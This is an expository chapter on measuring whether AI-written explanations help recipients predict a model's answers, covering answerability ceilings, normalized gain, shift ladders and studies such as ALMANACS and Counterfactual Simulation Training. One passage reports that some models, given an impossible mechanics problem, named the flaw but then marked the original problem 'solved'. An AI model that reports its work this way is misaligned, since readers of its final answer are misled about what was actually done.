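The best-known argument over unanswerable test items is about puzzles rather than explanations, but any tester could make the same mistake. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave language models puzzles of increasing size to see where their reasoning breaks down. In one puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The boat held two people when there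 were two or three pairs, and three people when there were more. Accuracy fell to zero as the number of pairs grew, and the researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit in the models.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. The models had therefore received zeros on puzzles that could not be solved. This would have been easy to check. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, give the number of possible arrangements of *n* pairs and a boat as 2<sup>2*n*+1</sup>, which is 8,192 for six pairs, and a computer can search all of them almost instantly.

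Lawsen's comment also had problems. Its first version contained two errors, which a later version corrects. Lawsen writes that models got zeros for correctly recognizing unsolvable puzzles, but the comment includes no replies in which they did so.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues restricted the analysis to fewer than six pairs. They described the larger puzzles as less suitable for testing planning because they need a boat that holds four. They also argued that their main finding still holds, since most of the models failed at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 crossings. One of those models could solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle in 31 moves.

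Later tests support both the criticism and this part of the reply. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable puzzles, ten times each. The model had little trouble with three pairs and a two-person boat. A language model from the same year can therefore solve the three-pair puzzle, and the earlier models' failures on it were real.

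Gemini also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The solution takes 197 crossings but almost no planning, because a boat for four allows a simple repeated routine in which two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and everyone always stays with their own agent. Gemini did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, the largest puzzle that can be solved with a boat that size.

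This last result explains why the mistake was so hard to see. Accuracy falls up to five pairs because the puzzles get harder, and it is zero from six pairs on because they are unsolvable. On a graph, this looks like one smooth decline to zero. A shift ladder for explanations can produce the same pattern if its upper rungs contain more and more applicants with foreign debts.

If testers first confirm that every puzzle has a solution, a score of zero cannot be due to unsolvable puzzles. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) computed a shortest solution for every puzzle before they trained two small models on them. Both models failed every River Crossing puzzle, although all of those puzzles could be solved.

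The required form of the answer can also make an item unanswerable. Lawsen noted that writing out every move for a large Tower of Hanoi takes more text than the models are allowed to produce. A puzzle with 15 disks needs 32,767 moves. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens (word fragments) per move, that is roughly 330,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves instead, several models did very well, though in only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues then dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also replied that models typically made their first error around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks, when their output was still far below the limit. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time and still saw failures at around eight disks. So the length limit made the largest puzzles unanswerable, but it doesn't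 explain the failures on the smaller ones.

### Estimating the ceiling by repeated sampling

A puzzle either has a solution or it doesn't, but for most probe items the tester has to estimate the best a recipient could do.

If the concern is an inconsistent model, the tester can put each probe item to it many times and note how often it gives its most common answer. Averaging that share over all items gives the score of an imaginary recipient, or oracle, who always predicts the most common answer:

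oracle accuracy = average over items of (share of runs that give the item's most common answer)

Mayne and colleagues did this for two of the models whose explanations they tested:

| Explained model | Control accuracy | Accuracy with explanations | Oracle accuracy | Measured normalized gain | Highest possible normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | about 93.6% | 35.6% | 77.8% |
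| gemma-3-27B-it | 71.0% | 81.1% | about 97.4% | 34.9% | 91.0% |

(The oracle accuracies follow from the other figures. For Qwen3-32B, 77.8% of the 28.8 points above the control is 22.4 points, and adding those to 71.2% gives 93.6%.)

Inconsistency therefore explains some of the shortfall but not most of it, as Mayne and colleagues conclude. The two models' measured gains are almost equal, but because Qwen is less consistent than Gemma, its explanations achieved 46% of the possible gain, compared with only 38% for Gemma's.

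These figures are upper limits. The oracle has the most common answer to every question, and no explanation of reasonable length could contain all those answers. Repeated sampling also can't detect missing facts. The lending model treats debts in yen the same way every time, so the oracle correctly predicts its decisions on applicants with those debts, although no actual reader does.

Too few runs push the estimate up further. If a model is equally likely to approve or reject an applicant, the true ceiling on that item is 50%. But three runs always produce a majority, and the more common answer's share averages 75%. With ten runs, that average is still 62%. The tester can avoid this by using one batch of runs to find the most common answer and a fresh batch to measure how often it comes up.

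Sampling also misses some inconsistency if the model runs with its randomness switched off, because it then gives the same answer every time. The estimated ceiling is 100%, even if a trivial rewording would flip the answer. Varying the wording a little between runs helps.

An ideal explanation would mention the inconsistency, for example by saying that an application was a close call. Mayne and colleagues write that they never saw a model report this kind of uncertainty. Reporting it wouldn't raise the ceiling when recipients have to answer yes or no, but it would help if they could answer with a probability.

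### Estimating it from people who do well

The tester can also find a lower bound on the ceiling, since the ceiling must be at least as high as any score that someone has reliably reached. That score might come from an expert on the lending model or from the best of the ordinary recipients.

The best recipient's score needs a correction for luck. If 20 recipients each answer 50 items and all have a true accuracy of 70%, the highest score will be about 82% on average. Giving the top scorers a second set of items removes most of this error. An expert may also know too much to represent ordinary readers. Someone who has memorized the exchange rates will score well on foreign debts, but ordinary readers of a thirty-word explanation won't.

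A positive control fits the definition of the ceiling most closely, because its readers are ordinary recipients with an explanation of the permitted kind. If these readers score 80% on the probe items, the ceiling is at least 80%, apart from sampling error. Their careless mistakes make the estimate a little low. The main obstacle is that the tester must know the true rule to explain it well, which is why the ALMANACS benchmark includes a check on a synthetic model whose rule is known.

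Deliberately bad explanations are also useful, for checking that the test gives them low scores. Chen and colleagues made a model explain answers it had not chosen. Those explanations had a precision of 38.2%, compared with 83.4% for the normal ones. If both had scored about the same, the results would not have been evidence about the ceiling or anything else.

### Letting recipients abstain

The tester can also ask readers of the positive control to mark the items that it doesn't settle. If it settles a share *s* of the items, and guessing on the rest succeeds at a rate *g*, then:

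ceiling = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *g*

With 60% of the items settled and a coin flip on the others, the ceiling is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%.

Readers of the positive control, or people who know the rule, have to mark which items can be answered. If readers of the explanation under test set the ceiling, a vague explanation lowers the score it is measured against. For example, "The bank considered all the circumstances" doesn't settle any item, so its readers could abstain from every one without making a mistake. For the same reason, a tester who scores only the settled items should report how many there were.

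In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 language models 30 pairs of mechanics problems to test how far one can trust a recipient's decision to abstain. One problem in each pair had a solution. In the other, one changed value or assumption made the situation impossible, such as a load heavier than the beam could carry. Each reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve", and nothing in the prompt warned that a problem might be flawed.

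Models that were better at solving problems were not always readier to abstain. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 separate problems and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones, while Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7. One small model, gpt-oss-120b, rejected 10 impossible problems but also 14 solvable ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand. A tester estimating the ceiling does not want to count rejections that only mean the problem was too difficult for the model.

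Models also make the opposite error of failing to reject an impossible problem. Three recent models together did this on 12 of their 90 impossible problems. In all 12 replies the model stated the flaw, and in 11 it then solved a corrected version of the problem and reported the original as solved. Anyone who read only the final word of these replies would have wrongly concluded that the models hadn't noticed the flaw.

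The wording also affected the results. Yang and Wang retested four models with "flawed" in place of "cannot solve" and asked them to name the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three solved fewer of the solvable ones.

This suggests including both answerable and unanswerable items in the test. For instance, two applicants might have debts in yen, with the exchange rate printed on only one form. A careful recipient answers the item with the exchange rate and abstains on the other, while someone who abstains on both is probably avoiding the arithmetic. Recipients may also need practice with both kinds. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) found that language models didn't learn to detect contradictory problems unless their training included such problems. When the training had none and penalized refusing a solvable problem, the models stopped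 refusing altogether.

### What a ceiling does to the normalized gain

Once the tester has an estimate *C* of the ceiling, it replaces the 1 in the formula:

corrected normalized gain = (*A*<sub>exp</sub> − *A*<sub>ctrl</sub>) / (*C* − *A*<sub>ctrl</sub>)

In the example from the discussion of difficulty, accuracy on the probe items was 72% with explanations and 52% without, and the normalized gain fell from 0.67 to 0.42. If the ceiling on the probe items is 80%, explanations could have raised accuracy by at most 28 points. They raised it by 20, so the corrected gain is 0.71, which is slightly higher than the original 0.67 instead of much lower.

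The tester should correct both figures for their ceilings. If the ceiling on items like the teaching ones is 95%, their normalized gain rises from 0.67 to 0.80. In that case, the explanation did lose some of its value, but much less than it first seemed.

Leaving out the unanswerable items gives the same result, as long as everyone guesses on them. Suppose 40 of the 100 probe items are coin flips and each group gets 20 of those right. On the other 60, recipients with explanations get 52 right and the control group gets 32, so the explanation closed 20 points of a 28-point gap, which is 0.71 again. But if the explanation misleads its readers on the unanswerable items, leaving them out hides the harm. A reader of B who treats yen as pounds might reject every applicant with foreign debts, while the control group gets about half of those applicants right.

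### Setting the ceiling before the results are in

The correction is easy to abuse. These are the values for the same two scores under different ceilings:

| Ceiling | Points available above the control | Corrected normalized gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 48 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 38 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 28 | 0.71 |
| 72% | 20 | 1.00 |

A tester who can choose the ceiling after seeing the results can make any explanation with a positive gain look perfect. This can happen in good faith. Explanation A's readers got all 30 recent hires wrong, and a tester reviewing those errors might reason that A doesn't mention employment, so its readers had no way of knowing. Without those 30 applicants, A's readers score 70 out of 70, and the evidence of the surrogate rule is gone. That reasoning is mistaken because the ceiling depends on whether any permitted explanation could settle an item, not on whether A did,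 and explanation B settles all 30.

To address this, the tester establishes the ceiling before any recipient takes the test. They check that each item has an answer, sample the explained model on it, list the facts a reader would need, and try out the positive control on a separate group. Whoever decides which items to exclude shouldn't know how readers of the explanation under test did on them. The same exclusions apply to every explanation and to the control.

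Sometimes a flaw is discovered only after the test, as it was with River Crossing. Removing the puzzles with six or more pairs was still legitimate because they have no solution, which anyone can confirm without looking at any model's score. It would not be legitimate to remove an item just because every reader got it wrong. When a flaw can't be proved mathematically, the tester can publish the results with and without the disputed items. If the explanation succeeds only without them, people can then judge whether removing them was justified.

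## Experiments with language models as recipients

Human recipients cost money, get tired and remember earlier questions. A language model can answer thousands of probe items, with explanations in one run and without them in the next, so even the larger sample sizes calculated earlier are practical. But a language model has already learned a lot about most tasks in training, so testers have to work out whether its correct answers come from the explanations or from that training.

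### Explained examples without a deliberate shift

In the simplest experiments, the probe items come from the same source as the teaching items. Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, had a large model, LLaMA-65B, explain questions to a small one, LLaMA-7B. The questions came from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. In each of five rounds, the large model picked and explained two questions, and the researchers added these examples to the small model's prompt. The small model then answered other StrategyQA questions alone.

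The small model's accuracy rose from 55% to 61.6% with the large model's explanations. Only part of that gain came from the explanations, because examples with answers and no explanations raised accuracy to 59%. Saha and colleagues report an advantage over this control of up to 4 points (p = 0.04). When the small model studied its own explanations instead, its accuracy fell over successive rounds. Those explanations had the same form as the large model's, so the gain probably didn't come just from learning to write out some facts before answering.

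Explanations helped about twice as much when the small model could read them while answering. In a separate test, the large model explained every test question, and accuracy rose from 61.1% to 69.4%. (The starting point was higher because the prompt already contained examples with human-written explanations.)

Because all the questions came from StrategyQA, the experiment can't show whether the small model learned something about reasoning in general or only something about StrategyQA.

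### Held-out phrases in ALMANACS

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) built *ALMANACS*, an early benchmark with a deliberate shift. They generated its questions from templates, each a short scenario with five blanks and 15 possible phrases per blank. In one template, a doctor can save either a group of patients or a single patient, and the phrases determine the number of patients, who they are and what might follow from saving them. The teaching questions use only some of the phrases. The probe questions combine these in new ways and also include new ones. In Keysers and colleagues' terms, the shift changes both compounds and atoms, and the published scores don't separate the two.

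The benchmark has 12 topics with 15 templates each. Each template has 500 teaching questions and 50 probe questions. The researchers used it to explain two fairly small language models, flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl and vicuna-7b. They chose questions without an objectively correct answer, because otherwise a recipient could predict the model's answer just by solving the problem.

GPT-4 was the recipient. For each probe question, it received the ten most similar teaching questions from the same template, measured by cosine similarity of embeddings, along with the model's answers and any explanations. It then estimated the probability that the model would answer yes. The score is the KL divergence between this estimate and the model's actual probability, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. Scoring probabilities also means that a question the model is equally likely to answer yes or no, which would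 otherwise be unanswerable for the recipient, has a correct prediction of 50%.

Mills and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation. A counterfactual shows the most similar teaching question to which the model gave a clearly different answer. A rationalization is the model's own step-by-step account of its answer. Attention and integrated gradients both calculate which words mattered most. GPT-4 received the top 25 words or word fragments from each.

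| Method of prediction | Divergence, flan-alpaca | Divergence, vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the average answer | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Copy the answer to the most similar teaching question | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 without explanations | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with counterfactuals | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with rationalizations | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 with attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

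None of the four methods reliably beat the control. The best single result was for counterfactuals on sycophancy questions, where flan-alpaca's divergence fell from 0.19 to 0.15. But with 96 combinations of topic, method and model, a few improvements of this size could be luck.

Rationalizations seem to have made the predictions for vicuna worse, but almost all of the decline is in one topic, questions about the model's own abilities. On that topic, the KL divergence rose from 0.12 to 0.27, while the average absolute error stayed at 0.12. KL divergence penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a few very wrong predictions probably explain why only the divergence rose.

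The second row of the table is more evidence against cosine similarity as a measure of distance. For flan-alpaca, copying the answer to the most similar question was worse than always predicting the average.

### Whether GPT-4 could use a good explanation

A null result like this could mean that the explanations were bad or that GPT-4 can't use explanations. To find out which, the researchers replaced the language model with an artificial model whose rule they knew. This model gives each of the five phrases a number, multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability.

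They wrote two explanations of this rule as positive controls. The vague explanation ranked the blanks by influence and named the phrases that pushed the answer most strongly toward yes or no. The exact one gave the weights and the numbers for the phrases in the teaching questions. Neither included the numbers for held-out phrases.

GPT-4's divergence was 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with the vague one and 0.16 with the exact one. So the test can detect a good explanation, and GPT-4 can apply one to phrases it hasn't seen. Some of the improvement may have come from correcting unusually poor guesses, since GPT-4 without an explanation did worse than always predicting the average, which would have scored 0.41.

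The real models had less room for improvement, since the control's divergence was only 0.08 or 0.10, but that alone doesn't explain the null result. The vague explanation removed 44% of the divergence, and a similar reduction for flan-alpaca would have lowered its divergence from 0.10 to about 0.06, which would be easy to see in the table.

A more important difference is that the positive controls describe the rule for a whole template, whereas the four tested methods comment on one teaching question at a time. Mills and colleagues observe that the rationalizations discuss the details of their own example but not how the answer would change if those details changed. In the lending example, this is like comparing Explanation B with notes on individual applicants. The positive controls therefore show that GPT-4 can use a description of the whole rule, but not that notes on ten separate cases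 could have been enough.

GPT-4 also made mistakes that had nothing to do with the explanation. One probe question mentioned a boating accident, but the exact explanation gave no number for that phrase. GPT-4 sensibly used the number for a car accident. It then miscalculated the total as −1.24 instead of −1.14, dropped the minus sign and predicted a 78% chance of yes. Correct arithmetic gives about 24%. With the vague explanation, which required no arithmetic, GPT-4 guessed 15% for the same question. Anyone who saw only the 78% might have thought the new phrase caused the error.

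### How much of the null result comes from the shift

The benchmark can't show whether the explanations stopped working because of the shift. To test this, Mills and colleagues would have needed to compare GPT-4's explanation gain on the probe questions with its gain on new questions made only from teaching phrases. In their appendix, they make this comparison only for logistic regression, a simple statistical method that predicts the model's answer from the question's embedding.

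For comparison, they set aside 50 teaching-type questions from each template. The regression did significantly worse on the probe questions than on these. The model's answers varied about as much on both sets, and its average probability of answering yes was similar. This suggests that the new phrases and combinations did make prediction harder, at least for the regression. But the four explanation methods may have been just as useless on familiar phrases, in which case the shift would not explain the null result.

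The choice of templates is another complication. GPT-4 wrote 6,812 templates. The researchers dropped those to which the model gave nearly the same answer every time, then kept the 15 in each topic where the regression did worst. This removes trivial questions, but it also removes templates where the model follows a simple rule, which is what a short explanation can state best. On some of the remaining templates, the model's answers may follow no rule that fits in a few sentences.

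The way the templates were selected may have exaggerated the regression's drop too. If the researchers ranked the templates by the regression's errors on the same probe questions they used in the appendix, they would have kept some templates where it did badly by chance. Measuring the drop again on new questions would correct for this, as with the ImageNet photographs.

The result also depends on the recipient. On three of the topics, the researchers repeated the test with a weaker recipient, GPT-3.5-Turbo. Rationalizations reduced its divergence for vicuna from 0.15 to 0.12, while counterfactuals increased it to 0.18. Even with rationalizations, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than GPT-4 did without explanations (0.09). The researchers also tested ten human annotators on a sample of the questions from five topics and found no clear overall benefit from explanations.

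### Training a model to explain itself to a recipient

The explanations in ALMANACS were not trained to help a recipient. Hase and Potts trained explanations for this purpose with Counterfactual Simulation Training, which rewards a model when its written reasoning lets another model predict its behavior.

Most of their experiments use hints. For example, a multiple-choice question might come with a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The model writes out its reasoning and answers. The recipient reads all this and predicts what the model would have answered without the note. If the prediction is wrong, the untrained version of the model rewrites the reasoning to state whether the hint changed the answer. It gets up to ten attempts to write a version that leads the recipient to the correct prediction. Training then makes the successful version more likely and the failed one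 less likely.

As a control, another copy of the recipient sees the answer but not the reasoning. Training gives five times the usual weight to cases where seeing the reasoning changes whether the recipient is right.

In this design, the recipient's probe item is the explained item without the hint, so the two are always very close. The shift worth studying is between the questions and hints the model trained on and the ones the researchers tested it on.

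The score is also different from accuracy:

score = √(hit rate × (1 − false-alarm rate))

The hit rate is the share of hint-driven answers that the recipient attributes to the hint, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other answers that it wrongly attributes to the hint. Hints usually don't change the answer, so a recipient that never attributed an answer to the hint would be right most of the time but score zero on this measure.

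Scores rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets when the questions were new but the hints were the same as in training. The control's scores hardly changed, so the improvement came from the reasoning.

### New hints and new subjects

Hase and Potts used six hints for training and held out six others for testing. The training hints included professors' opinions, fake answer keys and a check mark next to one option. The held-out hints included something the user remembered from school, a plea from someone about to lose their job, and an answer from a Ouija board. For Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% on the training hints and from 35% to 70% on the held-out hints, so almost all of the improvement carried over to the new hints.

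The training also carried over to new subjects. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and tested it on three other datasets. The last column gives the share of the available improvement that the training achieved, calculated like a normalized gain.

| Test questions | Before training | After training | Increase | Share of available improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
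| MMLU (new questions) | 51.0% | 79.1% | 28.1 points | 0.57 |
| ARC (school science) | 54.7% | 89.8% | 35.1 points | 0.77 |
| ETHICS (everyday moral judgments) | 35.8% | 63.6% | 27.8 points | 0.43 |
| MedQA (medical board exams) | 24.7% | 71.8% | 47.1 points | 0.63 |

Only ETHICS shows a possible loss, and only on the normalized scale.

For this test, switching from general exam questions to medical ones is a small change, more like giving the loan applicants new names and towns, although it would look large on most measures of distance. In both subjects, the model has to report whether it followed an answer that the prompt suggested. The held-out hints are a better test, but they also all recommend an answer. A model that had learned only to mention anyone who recommends an answer, and to report whether the recommendation influenced its own answer, would do well on all of them.

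The held-out hints were still different enough to distinguish two training methods. Hase and Potts compared their rewriting method with plain reinforcement learning, which samples eight versions of the reasoning for each question and rewards the successful ones. Both methods used the same reward. On the trained hints, reinforcement learning took over ten hours to reach a score of 78%, which rewriting reached in two. On the held-out hints, rewriting scored 81%, but reinforcement learning leveled off at around 67%. Testing on the trained hints alone would have shown only that reinforcement learning was slower.

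### Hints against an answer

For hints against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%. The paper's abstract describes this as a failure to generalize, which could suggest that the researchers trained the model on hints in favor of an answer and tested it on hints against one.

An appendix describes an experiment that trained Qwen3-235B on four hints against an answer and tested it on the same four hints with new questions. The model reached a perfect score on the training questions, but its test score stayed at about 57%. What it learned therefore failed to generalize to new questions, even though the kinds of hint had not changed.

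The model being explained may have memorized what to write for each training question without learning to notice when a hint against an answer had influenced it. Two other causes are less likely. Hints against an answer weren't much weaker than hints in favor, since they changed the model's answer 18% of the time, compared with 22%. The recipient can probably follow negation, since it predicted correctly on the training questions.

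Negation's large effect is odd because every question had only two options, so telling the model that B is wrong gives it the same information as telling it that A is right. The difference of more than 30 points in improvement must therefore come from how the hints express that information or how the model responds to the wording.

Without the unshifted test, this result would have been easy to misread. The researchers would have seen a perfect training score on these four hints, then 57% on new hints against an answer. They could have blamed the shift for the drop, although the model does no better without one. Every series of shifted tests needs to start with an unshifted test, which uses new items from the same process as the teaching items.

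Hase and Potts don't report the reverse experiment, in which a model is trained on hints in favor and tested on hints against. It is still unknown whether the skill would transfer between the two kinds of hints.

### From hints to other questions

Hase and Potts also tried broader probe items, which were related questions written by a language model. For example, the new question might ask about the least instead of the most, or replace a mixture of minerals with a mixture of gases. The recipient had to use the reasoning on the original question to predict the answer to the related one.

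They trained separate models for this, and ordinary accuracy rose by only about two points. Even some of this improvement didn't come from the reasoning. On one set of moral questions and one of legal questions, predictions improved just as much in the control, where the recipient saw only the original answer, because the model had become more consistent from one question to the next and therefore easier to predict. On SNLI, a set of logical inference problems, the advantage of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4, and on another set of moral questions it grew from 1.5 to 3. On MMLU, there was no improvement.

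Hase and Potts also report no transfer between training on hints and training on related questions, though they give no figures. This result is consistent with hint training having taught models to report one kind of influence rather than to explain themselves in general.

Another of their experiments suggests why the broader task is so difficult. They moved the hint from the original question to the probe item, so the model had to describe how it would react to a hint it hadn't seen. The trained model guessed which hint would come. When it guessed wrong, for example by writing about a comment next to an answer when the probe item quoted a professor, its reasoning didn't help the recipient.

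That looks more like a problem with the items than a failed explanation. A short explanation can't cover every possible change to a question, and the model had no way of knowing which change to expect. Hase and Potts suggest that the same problem may have held back the results on related questions. If so, the answerability ceiling on those items is well below 100%, and a gain of two or three points is a larger share of what was possible than it seems. (It could still be a small share. Nobody has measured the ceiling.)

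### When the recipient already knows the task

Hase and Potts generated related questions and tried to keep only those that the explained model and the recipient answered differently. Otherwise the recipient could often have predicted the explained model's answer by answering the question itself.

Poché and colleagues found that their recipients could often predict a text classifier's outputs without any explanation, and they studied this problem in detail. Their classifiers sorted biographies by profession, film reviews by sentiment, and other texts by topic or emotion. The explanations were concepts that the classifier appeared to use, lists of influential words, or written reasons.

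For three of the four recipients, concept explanations generally improved accuracy by only one to three points over the matching control. Influential words reliably improved accuracy for just one recipient, and written reasons did not reliably improve it for any. The fourth recipient, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with most explanations than without them.

The explanations often didn't change the recipients' predictions. For any two prompts, the predictions were identical on 77% to 90% of items, even when one prompt had examples and explanations and the other had neither.

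On the IMDB film reviews, half of which the classifier got wrong, the recipients judged the reviews' sentiment themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. Given only the task description and category names, every recipient gave the true sentiment more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier on only 45% to 53% of reviews. Explicitly telling recipients to reproduce the classifier's output, even if they disagreed with it, generally lowered their scores.

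Good and bad explanations could also lead to the same score. For a classifier that distinguishes dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist category with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry". Another listed only words that counted against the category, such as "scholarship" and "professor". Recipients scored 71.2% with either explanation.

Testers can replace the category names with labels such as "Class 0" so that recipients can't answer from the names alone. But an explanation can then score well by revealing which name belongs to which label. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that does only this. It beat the control by 13.8 points and the best real method by 2.2, although it contains no information about how the classifier decides. Testers who hide the names should include an explanation like this one for comparison and be skeptical of any method that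 can't beat it.

The models in these experiments had at most 15 billion parameters, answered without writing out any reasoning, and had probably seen the tasks in training. Larger models might make better use of explanations, or they might rely even more on prior knowledge. Prior knowledge can't account for every null result, since explanations also didn't help on ALMANACS, whose questions have no objectively correct answers.

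### How harder items can inflate a gain

Poché and colleagues saw the clearest gains from explanations on the hardest task, telling apart similar emotions such as anger and annoyance, but they don't give a figure. Recipients without explanations scored lower on this task, which left more room for improvement, and an explanation is more useful to a recipient that can't easily answer without one.

This complicates tests of distribution shift, because shifted items are often also harder. The extra difficulty can raise the explanation gain even as the explanation gets worse.

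Suppose recipients use an explanation only when they are unsure of an answer. They are always right when they are sure, and they guess right half the time when they are unsure and have no explanation. On familiar items they are unsure 10% of the time, and the explanation always gives them the right answer. On shifted items they are unsure 40% of the time, and the explanation gives them the right answer in only 75% of those cases, because it conveys a surrogate rule.

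| | Control | With explanations | Explanation gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar items | 95% | 100% | 5 points | 1.00 |
| Shifted items | 80% | 90% | 10 points | 0.50 |

The explanation gain doubles, although the explanation has become less reliable. The normalized gain reveals the problem here, but it won't always. If recipients carelessly consulted the explanation for only half of the familiar items they were unsure about, they would score 97.5% on the familiar set. The normalized gain would then be 0.50 on both sets, and the surrogate rule would go unnoticed. But readers of a positive control would score 100% on the shifted items, ten points more than readers of the explanation under test.

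## Experiments that increase the shift in steps

Several causes can produce the same score on a single probe set. A shift ladder tests recipients on a series of probe sets, each further from the teaching items than the last. The results show where accuracy starts to fall and how fast, which rules out some of these causes.

### Building a ladder

Suppose a tester suspects that the lending model cares about employment. Each rung of the ladder has 100 applicants, half of them with debts below 40% of income. Names, towns, debts and wording vary in the same way on every rung, and only the time in the current job changes:

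| Rung | Time in current job | Readers of A | Readers of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Five years or more, as in the teaching items | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | Three years | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 18 months | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | Eight months | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | One month | 50% | 100% |

Explanation A leaves out the employment condition, so its readers wrongly approve every low-debt applicant from rung 3 on. The tester learns that A fails and that the missing condition takes effect somewhere between 8 and 18 months. If the debts had also moved closer to the 40% limit on each rung, harder arithmetic could have caused the same drop in accuracy.

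Changing one factor at a time can produce impossible cases, because some features are linked. Mayne and colleagues tried an earlier method that edits a single feature of a medical record, and one result described a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. Nobody can say what a sensible model should predict for such a patient. Testers can avoid these cases by changing linked features together, or by looking for real records that differ only slightly.

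The rungs should also be equally difficult for people who have no explanation. The tester can try the items on a separate group of such people and replace some until the group scores about the same on every rung. As when matching on difficulty, this group should have learned from both recent hires and long-serving employees.

It helps to repeat some items, perhaps 20, at every step. If each step uses different recipients, their scores on these anchor items show whether the groups are equally able.

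Finally, the tester should choose the shift sizes before seeing any results. Five sizes give four comparisons between neighboring sizes. If accuracy is the same at every size and each comparison has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is close to 20%. A tester who keeps adding sizes until accuracy drops will eventually get a drop. If the experiment suggests a threshold between 8 and 18 months, a second experiment with finer steps and new applicants can test that.

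Rungs with evenly spaced labels may be different distances apart. ImageNet-C, a set of deliberately damaged photographs that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, has five severity levels for each type of damage. For one type of random noise, the strengths are 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38, so the last step is three times as large as the first. A classifier that loses the most accuracy between levels 4 and 5 hasn't necessarily reached a breaking point. In the lending ladder, the largest step (from five years to three) has no effect, while a step of ten months halves the accuracy of A's readers.

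### Reading the results

These invented results show three patterns. Readers of the explanation have identical scores in the first two:

| Pattern | Group | Rung 0 | Rung 1 | Rung 2 | Rung 3 | Rung 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the explained group falls | With explanations | 90% | 85% | 80% | 75% | 70% |
| | Control | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Both groups fall together | With explanations | 90% | 85% | 80% | 75% | 70% |
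| | Control | 70% | 65% | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| Accuracy collapses at one rung | With explanations | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| | Control | 70% | 70% | 70% | 50% | 50% |

When only the explained group's scores fall, the items haven't become harder for people without explanations, so the explanation is most likely becoming less useful. By rung 4 it doesn't help at all. If the explained group later scored below the control group, the explanation would be misleading people, which would be strong evidence of a surrogate rule.

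If readers of a positive control stay at 95% at every step while the first group falls, the first group's explanation is at fault. If both groups fall, the tester should suspect that the items are harder or unanswerable, though the control readers may have picked up the surrogate rule too.

A collapse at one rung usually means that something specific changed there, and reading the items is the quickest way to find out what. The explanation may omit a condition that matters at that rung, like the one-year minimum. The rung may also require a fact that nobody has, for example if it introduces debts in foreign currencies. Both groups in the table drop to 50%, as they would by guessing. A positive control can again distinguish the two cases.

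The pattern also depends on how the tester builds the rungs. The employment ladder shortens every applicant's time in the job, so the accuracy of A's readers drops sharply between two rungs. If each rung instead replaced another 20 of the 100 applicants with recent hires, half of them with low debts, A's readers would lose ten points per rung. The decline would look gradual even though A's flaw is the same. A gradual decline is therefore not evidence that an explanation becomes steadily less reliable for cases further from the original distribution.

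Small steps are also hard to detect. With 100 items per rung, the margin of error on a change in explanation gain is about 12 points, as calculated earlier, so the tester could not distinguish any single five-point step in the table from noise. The tester would have to fit a trend across all five rungs or use many more items.

### Less and less familiar combinations

The best-known experiment of this kind tested neural networks and did not involve explanations. Keysers and colleagues trained three types of network to translate their film questions into formal queries, using splits that increased compound divergence (unfamiliar combinations) while keeping atom divergence (unfamiliar parts) close to zero.

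Accuracy fell steeply as compound divergence rose. All three networks translated more than 95% of the questions correctly on a random split but averaged below 20% on the most divergent splits.

Three years later, *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) showed that the questions in those splits were answerable. It used prompts that had a language model break each question into parts before translating it, and the model averaged about 95% on the same splits. Until then, one could have wondered whether the splits were fair, since the training questions might not have prepared a network for such combinations.

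That doesn't prove that the original networks could have learned the answers from their training questions alone. The later model was also trained on a vast amount of other text, and people had designed its prompts for this task. Similarly, a recipient of an explanation may score well because of background knowledge that the intended readers lack. Still, the result suggests that a distant rung isn't necessarily impossible just because every recipient so far has failed on it.

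### Explanations tested on close neighbors

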